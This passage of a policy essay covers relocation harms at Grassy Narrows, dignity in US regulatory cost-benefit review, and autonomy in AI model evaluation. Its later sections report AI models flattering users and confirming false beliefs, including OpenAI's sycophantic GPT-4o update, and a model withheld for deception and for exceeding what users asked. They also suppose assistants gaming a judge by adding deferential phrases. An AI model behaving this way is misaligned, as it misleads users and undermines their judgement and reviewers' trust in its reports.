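The effects of relocation are much harder to determine at Grassy Narrows, an Ojibwe community in north-western Ontario. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Grassy Narrows*, the Department of Indian Affairs moved the residents about 8 kilometres in 1963, to a new reserve with a road to the nearest town. The road allowed the government to provide a school, electricity and better social services. Judged by services alone, the plan was an improvement, although Rodgers and Keewatin say in *Return to Grassy Narrows* that the promised electricity and running water took more than a decade to arrive.

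On the old reserve at Grassy Narrows, families had lived in cabins that were often kilometres apart, and they met for feasts and to settle disagreements. Ivy Keewatin, who grew up there, recalls that anyone who got angry with a neighbour had to paddle a mile or two to say so. The new houses stood close together, and Keewatin remembers fights, fires, drugs and bootleg alcohol. Distance had helped sustain the community at Grassy Narrows, as closeness had in the West End, so a planner who treated density as either a good or a bad sign for community would have misjudged one of the two places.

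Rodgers and Keewatin report that less than 10% of deaths at Grassy Narrows between 1959 and 1963 were violent, including suicides, and that the share was 80% between 1974 and 1978. These percentages are imprecise because the number of deaths was small, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

But a chemical plant upstream had begun dumping mercury into the river system in 1962, a year before the move, and by 1970 it had dumped about 9,000 kilograms. Mercury damages the nervous system and can cause memory loss, slurred speech and poor coordination, which outsiders could easily mistake for drunkenness. The mercury also led Ontario to ban commercial fishing on the river system in 1970, which took away the community's main source of income. By 1974 the same people had gone through relocation, poisoning and the loss of their work. Many had also been taken from their families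 to residential schools as children, and dams built in the 1950s had already damaged the wild rice harvest.

Separating these causes would require comparison with a similar community that had either moved or been poisoned, but not both. Yearly death records would help a little, because a rise in violence before 1970 could not be due to the fishing ban, though it could still be due to mercury.

Mercury has received more official attention, partly because doctors can test for it. A normal blood level is about 20 parts per billion, and tests at Grassy Narrows found levels between 45 and 289. A 1986 settlement set up a board that pays people for mercury-related disability based on neurological tests. Those tests cannot show how much of someone's trouble came from the move. Keewatin says the mercury explanation was "only part of the story." She was 19 when she heard about the new reserve, and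 she was excited. Her father, a fishing guide and chief, was upset from the start, and at the time she could not understand why.

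## Dignity in American cost-benefit review

The officials who scored Boston's West End had no instructions to consider community, but federal regulators have had written permission to consider dignity since 2011, when President Barack Obama included it in an order on how agencies should justify new rules. Two Justice Department rules, one on wheelchair access and one on rape in prisons, illustrate how regulators treat a good that a review names but does not quantify.

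### From the agency to the reviewing office

As Lisa Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies since 1993 to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules. An agency drafts a rule and an impact analysis, in which it forecasts the rule's effects and compares the rule with alternatives. The agency sends both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA normally has up to 90 days to clear the rule, ask for changes or send it back. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises the rule and sends it to OIRA again before making it final.

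Unlike the overseers of an incomprehensible plan, OIRA's staff can understand the rules they review. But they do not usually visit the prisons or restaurants those rules cover, so they depend heavily on the agency's forecast.

OMB's instructions for these forecasts are in Circular A-4, first issued in 2003. Agencies should put a money value on each effect where they can. When they can't do this for an important benefit, they should use break-even analysis, working out how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the benefit is plausibly that large.

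Obama's Executive Order 13563 tells agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible. It adds that they "may consider (and discuss qualitatively)" values such as equity, human dignity, fairness and distributive impacts. Because the order says "may", an agency that ignores dignity does not violate it. The Regulatory Review's *Obama's Order on Equity and Regulatory Analysis* (2011) points out that Obama described these values as "difficult or impossible to quantify", and that the word "impossible" does not appear in Clinton's order. Obama did not give agencies a method for weighing these values.

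### Toilets and the price of humiliation

Some wheelchair users get onto a toilet by moving sideways from the chair, which requires space beside the toilet. The 1991 accessibility standards did not require enough of it in single-user toilet rooms. Someone who needed to transfer sideways could ask for help, bring a companion or stay away. Wheelchair users would have noticed the problem the first time they tried to use such a room, but the Access Board, the federal body that writes accessibility guidelines, did not publish a revision until 2004. It estimated the revision's costs but not its benefits. The Justice Department estimated both when it adopted the revised standards in 2010.

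The Department's analysts estimated that more space would save about five and a half minutes per use, according to the rule's explanatory text, which the accessibility website Corada reprints as *Water Closet Clearances*. To calculate the benefits, they multiplied the time saved by an hourly value, which was lower for places people visit for leisure than for workplaces. They also added a premium for a better experience, based on evidence from public transport, such as how much more passengers value sitting than standing.

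The Department of Justice acknowledges in its summary of the cost-benefit analysis that the analysts did not put a value on humiliation. It gives the example of a wheelchair user who can use a restaurant's toilet alone for the first time.

The whole package of nearly 120 requirements easily passed without counting such benefits. At a 7% discount rate, which reduces the value of future amounts, it had monetized benefits of $22.0 billion and costs of $12.8 billion. But the two requirements for more space in single-user toilet rooms failed when the Department considered them separately. Rooms with doors that open inwards are more expensive to alter, because the door takes up space, and fewer people would benefit. The Department therefore did a separate break-even calculation for each type, leaving out places where state or local building codes already required the space:

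| Step | Door opens outwards | Door opens inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Costs minus monetized benefits, over the life of the rule | $454 million | $266 million |
| The same shortfall per year | $32.6 million | $19.1 million |
| Uses per year by people who would benefit | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Value per use needed to break even | about 5 cents | about $2.20 |

The value in the last row has to cover everything the analysts left out, including safety, independence, and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation. The Department judged that people with disabilities would value these at much more than 5 cents per use, and probably at more than $2.20. It adopted both requirements. It also cited the purpose of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which is to end discrimination, according to Corada's copy of the rule.

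Two requirements therefore passed only because the Department considered dignity, along with safety and independence. This was before Obama's executive order, so the Department did not need an order that mentioned dignity to consider it.

The 5-cent result is convincing. Even if the Department had overestimated the number of uses tenfold, each use would need to be worth only about 48 cents. The same error for doors that open inwards would raise the threshold to $22, and reasonable people could disagree about whether each use is worth that much. The Department had not measured dignity, so it would have had to settle such a disagreement using its experience and informed judgement.

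### Prison rape and the number of victims

Congress passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act in 2003, and in 2012 the Justice Department issued national standards under it on matters such as staffing, training, searches and investigations. The Department's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimates that full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year, and that more than 209,400 people were victims of sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008.

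This time the analysts put a money value on the harm. Their preferred method added up the costs of abuse to the victim, such as medical and mental health care, plus a sum for pain and suffering based mainly on jury awards. They valued sparing an adult the most serious kind of abuse at about $480,000, and sparing a juvenile the equivalent at $675,000. They estimated that ending all the abuse would be worth about $52 billion a year.

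The analysts did not know how much abuse the standards would prevent, so they calculated how much the standards would have to prevent to justify their cost. Compliance in prisons would cost $64.9 million a year, and ending sexual abuse there would be worth $20.6 billion. The cost is 0.31% of that benefit, so the standards would break even if they reduced abuse by 0.31%, or 282 of the 89,700 victims in prisons each year. The analysts made similar calculations for jails and juvenile facilities. They had no usable figures on abuse in police and court lockups or in community facilities, so there they divided the cost by the average value of sparing an adult victim, about $248,000.

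| Type of facility | Cost per year | Fewer victims per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9 million | 282 |
| Jails | $163.4 million | 686 |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9 million | 266 |
| Police and court lockups | $95.5 million | 385 |
| Community confinement | $12.8 million | 52 |
| Total | $468.5 million | 1,671 |

Other assumptions about the number of victims and the value of sparing them gave totals between 1,667 and 2,329. The Department thought the standards could reasonably achieve the required reduction. One state agency objected that no data existed for predicting their effectiveness, but the reduction is so small that the Department's conclusion seems fair.

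The toilet calculation was an estimate of how much dignity and related benefits would have to be worth to justify the costs, while the prison calculation was an estimate of how many people the standards would have to protect. The prison result was favourable before the Department considered dignity separately. The jury awards probably already included some of the harm to dignity, since juries that compensate people for the suffering caused by rape are unlikely to ignore humiliation.

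In a separate discussion of benefits without a money value, the Department lists preventing the loss of dignity and privacy when officials collect evidence from victims, the fear of rape among other inmates, and the worry of their families. It describes the constitutional commitment to dignity and equality as "paramount". A coalition of religious leaders suggested adding the moral benefit to society of reducing the rape of inmates, but the Department put this in a footnote because it was more "inchoate and abstract" than the other benefits.

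A think tank complained that the Department had underestimated the unquantifiable benefits. The Department replied that nobody can estimate their true value, so it was not clear how anyone could underestimate it. But it also wrote that counting these benefits would reduce the break-even numbers "substantially", which seems to require the kind of estimate it had said nobody could make.

The think tank also wanted stricter standards, which the Department rejected. Break-even analysis helps little with this kind of disagreement because it compares a rule with having no rule. To choose between a strict rule and a stricter one, reviewers need to know what the extra protection is worth, and at that point they can easily drop an unquantified good even though everyone agrees it is important.

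Dignity had no role in the other cost test the standards had to pass. The Act forbids standards that impose "substantial additional costs" compared with existing spending on prisons. The Department compared the standards' $468.5 million cost with the $79.5 billion that correctional agencies had spent in 2008, and concluded that an increase of 0.6% was not substantial. It refused to subtract benefits from the costs because it read the Act as a limit on what prison authorities would have to spend.

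### Why respect does not show up in outcomes

Dignity concerns how others treat and regard a person, and people can violate it without changing anything a reviewer would normally measure. One of the Justice Department's examples is a high-school student with a mobility impairment who has to reach the auditorium stage by a "back alley" route while classmates go up directly. The student still arrives on time and takes part, so a school's count of students with disabilities on stage would be the same as if the student had gone up directly.

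An indicator could record the route, but reviewers would also need to know who else uses it and why. A side entrance can be an insult if only wheelchair users come in that way, even when the door is wide and the path is short, but it isn't one if everybody does. To score this, an analyst would have to describe people's standing relative to one another as well as what each person gets.

Asking people whether they feel respected would improve a review, but people can lose dignity without knowing it. A prisoner whom guards secretly watch in the shower for amusement would have nothing to report on a survey. People may also adapt. Someone who has needed help in every restaurant toilet for twenty years may no longer find it humiliating.

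The same measure can both protect dignity and harm it. The staffing and video-monitoring requirements were the most expensive of the prison standards, at $120 million a year. Cameras can deter assaults, but they also reduce the privacy of people who already have very little. An agency that counted only cameras, or only assaults, would miss either the protection or the harm.

### Willingness to pay and its critics

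Rachel Bayefsky's *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014) argues that agencies should consider dignity without giving it a money value. Bayefsky recognises the appeal of monetising it, which is that agencies would have to turn a "squishy" factor into concrete numbers and could not justify an expensive rule merely by invoking an abstract concept.

The standard way to produce such a number is to measure willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for something. This measure misdescribes dignity, because a poor person cannot offer as much as a rich person to avoid the same humiliation, although their dignity is equal. It also treats respect as something the victim must buy, when other people already owe it. If a restaurant turned away black customers, we would not excuse the owner on learning that those customers would have paid only a dollar each to be let in.

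Analysts could instead ask how much compensation people would accept for a violation. Like willingness to pay, this method produces a price, but it at least assumes that people were entitled to better treatment. In the prison analysis, the estimate for the most serious abuse of an adult was $310,000 using willingness to pay and $480,000 using the compensation method. The two methods used different data, so the starting assumption may not explain the whole gap.

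Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, defend a narrower use of willingness to pay. Many people are worse off when they know that others are suffering abuse, and Posner and Sunstein argue that the best way to measure this loss is to ask people what they would pay to prevent the abuse. They accept that this loss is not the main reason to protect moral values. The resulting figure would measure how much the public cares about prisoners, which could be very little, and not how badly the prisoners' dignity had suffered.

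Another reply to Bayefsky is that break-even analysis already gives dignity enough weight without pricing it. Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA when Obama signed the 2011 order, argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that agencies should quantify what they can, acknowledge what they cannot, and use break-even analysis to decide what to do. People can agree that avoiding humiliation in a restroom is worth more than 5 cents without knowing what dignity is worth. Reviewers can also ask what society should spend to prevent a humiliation, rather than what the victim would pay, which avoids much of the problem with willingness to pay.

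This reply is persuasive when the threshold is very low or very high. For thresholds in between, reviewers can use the calculation to identify exactly what they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

Break-even analysis also requires someone to notice that dignity is at stake. For both of these rules, Congress had already passed a law about the people concerned, and advocacy groups commented on the prison standards. The assembly of the invented region could do a similar calculation for its fifteen-year plan. Median household income would rise by €7,000 a year, so, leaving aside health and safety, the plan would fail if a typical household's loss of dignity was worth more than that. Members could sensibly debate this figure, but they would have no reason to do the calculation if nobody told them that residents would have to appeal to software against decisions by other software.

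### The risk of refusing every trade

Naming dignity could also make reviewers unwilling to trade it for anything. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as money, a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Participants were outraged if the administrator chose the other needs. Even when the administrator saved the boy, they thought worse of one who had deliberated for a long time than of one who had decided quickly. When the choice was between two children's lives, long deliberation made the administrator look better.

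A reviewer who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid even discussing how much to spend on protecting dignity. That can do harm, since a prison that spends money on one protection has less for others and for medical care. Reviewers might also reject a plan that would save many lives because it involves a minor indignity.

In a 2003 article on sacred values, Tetlock reported that people often accept a taboo trade-off if someone describes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. An AI system that wrote its own summary page could therefore win approval for cutting appeals heard by humans by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the money saved would pay for extra hospital beds.

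American regulators have so far shown little sign of refusing to trade dignity against cost. Posner, in a response to Bayefsky's article, recalls that many commentators worried, or hoped, that the dignity provision would let regulators issue expensive rules that failed a cost-benefit test. In the prison standards, the Department called dignity paramount but still kept costs down and gave facilities flexibility. In the accessibility rule, it let private businesses keep toilet rooms that met the 1991 standards until they next altered them, which left some customers without enough space for years. These are only two rules from one department, but its officials clearly did not treat dignity as beyond all trade-offs. The Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment sets a minimum standard for the treatment of prisoners, but most decisions about cost concern protections above that minimum.

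### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In January 2021 President Joe Biden told OMB to revise Circular A-4. According to the National Law Review, Biden wanted regulatory review to promote human dignity, among other aims, and to account fully for benefits that are difficult or impossible to quantify. OMB issued the final revision on 9 November 2023, and it began to apply in March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Among other changes, the revision lowered the discount rate, gave more attention to who gains and who loses, and counted the global effects of climate change.

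The Trump administration withdrew the revision almost immediately after taking office in 2025, which brought back the 2003 version. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

Agencies may still discuss dignity, because the 2003 circular allows unquantified benefits and Obama's order remains in place. President Donald Trump has extended OIRA review to independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) tells agencies to assess costs and benefits, including those they can describe only qualitatively.

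An October 2025 memo from OIRA's acting administrator treats some unquantified benefits more favourably than others. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, describes it in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). Agencies that repeal rules can claim certain benefits, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom", without quantifying them. It is reasonable to consider freedom, which is as hard to quantify as dignity. But the memo also cuts OIRA's review of deregulation from 90 days to 28, or to 14 for the repeal of "factually unlawful rules". Shapiro thinks this leaves practically no time to consider the consequences.

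Suppose an agency proposed to repeal the toilet standards under this memo. It could estimate the construction costs saved and claim more freedom for business owners without quantifying it. It could leave out the humiliation of customers who need the space, since Obama's order says only that agencies "may" consider dignity. OIRA would have at most four weeks to ask about those customers.

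## Autonomy and the approval ratings of AI assistants

The Justice Department's officials knew that their figures left out dignity, and they discussed it separately. Autonomy is easier to overlook in a review. Evidence from AI assistants in 2025 and 2026 suggests that people sometimes give higher ratings to conversations in which they hand over their own judgement. A reviewer could miss this because user approval seems to cover autonomy, since people who feel that a product is making their decisions for them would presumably complain or stop using it.

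Releasing an AI assistant is also one of the closest parallels to approving an incomprehensible plan. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how it will treat a lonely or angry user. So the company's staff have to rely on test scores and on how much people like the new version.

### OpenAI's review of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 about 500 million people used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most of them talked to GPT-4o, a model the company updated every few months. In the training for these updates, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and the model becomes more likely to give highly rated ones. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and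 safe, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights together form a proxy for how good an answer is.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward signal. That main signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

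OpenAI describes four stages of review:

1. In offline tests, staff run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The update's results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
2. In "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some of them said this version felt slightly off.
3. In safety tests, staff check for serious dangers. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress.
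4. In A/B tests, a small number of users get the new version, and staff compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. These users seemed to like the update.

None of these stages included a specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that its rival Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

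Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the update, known inside the company as HH, did best of several candidates in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. After these results, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did its vibe check and thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, decision-makers released the model despite a specific warning about sycophancy.

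### Why the good numbers won

OpenAI describes its decision to launch the update as a choice between positive test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it. The testers could not say how many users would be worse off or by how much, so nobody could weigh their concern against a measured rise in daily use.

The company also had commercial reasons to trust user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025 the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes how GPT-4o became popular after OpenAI trained it heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. Early versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning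 but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily use as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept training on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI also misjudged what people used the product for. It writes that it had not focused on deeply personal advice, which had become much more common within a year. Flattering someone about a plan to leave her husband might affect her decision, so it could do more damage than flattery about a line of code.

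### Three days for one version and months for another

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Some users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

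This detection lag was very short compared with the eight years or more in Boston. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, many posted about it publicly, and the company still had the old model. The invented region's assembly would have none of these advantages after moving a third of its households.

But OpenAI had restored a version from March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Going back further would have undone gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

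One of the earliest signs of trouble was praise for ChatGPT in emails that Altman and other executives received in March. The senders were having extraordinary conversations with it and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. A company that looked only at approval would have had no reason to worry, but Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not establish how much the chatbot's flattery contributed, and OpenAI says it is uncertain how far AI causes such crises. However, the cases suggest that people might take longer to notice a milder version of the same problem than the quick rollback of HH would imply.

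### The new launch rules

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would give more weight to vibe checks. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions before release, and promised to announce even subtle changes. Its most important commitment was that concerns about a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a launch on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good.

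Later, in September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked it to do. But reviewers also had numbers to support their decision. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of bad behaviour, but not that it would do so because experienced testers had a bad feeling about a model that scored well.

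An earlier release is even less informative about the rule. In December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to the article that Low reposted. The employees may not have noticed any problem with the model's behaviour.

The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has limited the influence of user feedback on training and balances that feedback with expert review. By October 2026 the company was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they are wrong, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

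### A definition that fits a conversation

Flattery matters for autonomy because it can affect what people believe and decide. To measure such effects, researchers need a more precise idea of what a person loses. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide one in a study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

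- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- the person's value judgements are not true to their own values; or
- the person's actions do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. It might instead lead someone who knows the facts to accept, under pressure, that economic needs should come first. Or the person might care about the forest throughout but, for lack of time, submit a public comment written by the assistant that does not reflect their position.

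Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing wishes. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement could disempower someone even if that judgement is wise.

The definition covers much of what philosophers mean by autonomy, but it leaves out the range of choices people have. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered by understanding their situation and acting on their own values. By that standard, a resident of the invented region might count as fully empowered after software had assigned their job and rejected their appeal, as long as they understood what had happened and responded in line with their values. The definition also excludes a society's gradual loss of influence over its institutions, and it excludes loss of skill unless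 a person needs the skill to see clearly or act on their values.

### How often it happens

A user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness, which could go badly depending on how the doctor uses that influence.

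The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales, one for each part of the definition. Asking an assistant to check a draft message might be mild, but handing over decisions in many areas of life is severe. Software also grouped and summarised similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

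Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and about 5% of those on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to conversations about relationships.

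In the worst cases, the assistant agreed with a user who suspected a conspiracy against them, or declared a partner "toxic" after hearing only one side. Some users asked it to write every message to someone they were dating, including the emojis, and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. The assistant more often agreed with what users already suspected than made things up. Most users in these conversations wanted that agreement, and few pushed back.

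These numbers are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe case that the model rated as moderate still counts as agreement. The small model also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and Claude's users may differ from those of other assistants.

### Higher ratings until people regret what they did

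Sharma and colleagues also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations, on all three scales.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had really happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table combines the frequency of these signs in the December conversations with the results from the sample of rated ones:

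| What the assistant may have distorted | Signs that it had happened (December) | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Some users who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Their approval fell only after they had sent the message and seen its effects.

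The low ratings are less surprising given that the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. Someone who has just written that they instantly regretted sending a message is unlikely to click thumbs-up. A person who sent a message that didn't reflect their values and never realised it would not be in this group, so the result does not show that people generally notice a loss of autonomy once they have acted.

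The result for beliefs suggests that many users don't come to regret these conversations. Some accepted false beliefs and then ended relationships, lost money or confronted people they suspected, and most of them went on believing. They rated these conversations above average. OpenAI first responded to its sycophancy problem by promising to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with a message that someone regrets the next morning, but much less when the user still believes in a false conspiracy and is grateful to the assistant for revealing it.

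Approval is therefore worse than a missing indicator in these cases, because a thumbs-up can make a loss of self-direction look like an improvement. An inspector's score in the West End only omitted community. If the region's assembly added an approval poll to its summary page, residents who had come to rely on software for every decision might raise the approval score.

The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive answer. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the subject alone probably doesn't explain it. But people who confide in an assistant may rate it more generously whatever it tells them. The severe cases are also too rare to have much effect on overall approval, so a reviewer would be wrong to treat every popular assistant as a threat to autonomy.

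Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations during the year. The rise was gradual overall but sharp around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models. People may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

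### What a preference model rewards

Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the assistant using that model's scores as a reward signal, rather than directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would favour disempowering answers.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers chose the answer the preference model scored highest, first from a few answers and then from larger and larger sets, which optimizes harder for that score. Another model judged whether each chosen answer was disempowering.

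Harder optimization did not much change the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the preference model to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, and on these prompts the scores seem to have depended little on whether an answer respected autonomy. That is a better result than one would expect from the raw ratings or from the theorem that an omitted good falls to its minimum. Honesty may offer some protection, since an honest assistant would not confirm an imaginary conspiracy. But picking the best of 32 answers is mild optimization compared with training a model, and scores that ignore autonomy would not protect it if some other pressure reduces it.

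The judging model also sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". If a company rewarded assistants for passing this test, the assistants might learn to add the phrase and keep giving the same orders.

### Wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may be high because people have a robust desire to defer. Deferring is often sensible. Patients follow doctors' advice, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. A tired parent who asks an assistant to decide what's for dinner loses nothing important, and someone who knows they write badly when angry may be acting on their own values by letting software write the email.

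On this reading, high approval is good evidence that people are getting what they want, and a reviewer who marked an assistant down for its high approval would be paternalistic. Many people who missed GPT-4o after August 2025 would probably agree. Altman restored it for paying subscribers after users complained that GPT-5 was cold.

The desire to defer can explain why people ask for orders, but it does not easily explain why some say afterwards that the message they sent was not really theirs. It also does not justify false beliefs, because someone who asks whether a colleague is plotting against them presumably wants to know the truth. In the many cases between these, a transcript may not contain enough information to judge autonomy, because someone who has decided to delegate their correspondence can type the same words as someone who has gradually stopped trusting their own judgement.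 Autonomy depends on how they came to type those words, as in Sen's example of the person who fasts and the person who starves.

Experiments can settle part of this, because researchers decide who gets which assistant. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice but got no discernible long-term benefit to their well-being. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions people expressed. It is hard to explain this effect as a wish to defer, because someone who wants help with an essay has not asked for a different opinion.

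A newer paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), includes an experiment with 391 American adults. Each discussed a personal situation with a randomly assigned assistant, either sycophantic or neutral, then rated the emotional support, boost to self-esteem, information and certainty they had received. Because assignment was random, a difference in ratings can't come from generous raters choosing the more flattering assistant. But the ratings concern how supported people felt, and the paper's main conclusion is about their dealings with other people. A direct test of autonomy would need to ask participants about their values before the conversation and check, some weeks later, whether they had acted in line with those values.

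## Relationships in trials of companion chatbots

A loneliness score is a better indicator than a thumbs-up because it is based on people's answers about their lives, not about a product. Suppose the invented region's plan gives every resident over 70 a companion chatbot, an AI program that people talk to for company, and the assembly checks only whether loneliness falls. The assembly would find little reason to object in the trials so far, but it would also learn very little from them about whether residents still had friends.

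A common measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. It has 20 items, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and people mark how often each applies to them. One version scores each answer from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 60.

### Short trials

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran one of the larger trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the nine combinations, then compared loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

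Outcomes did not differ significantly between the assigned groups. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some advantages for voice over text, but the revised version from October 2025 does not. In every group, heavier use was associated with worse outcomes.

Neither result shows how companions would affect the assembly's residents. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so if talking to one made all of them slightly lonelier, the nine groups would still look alike. People also chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have made them talk more.

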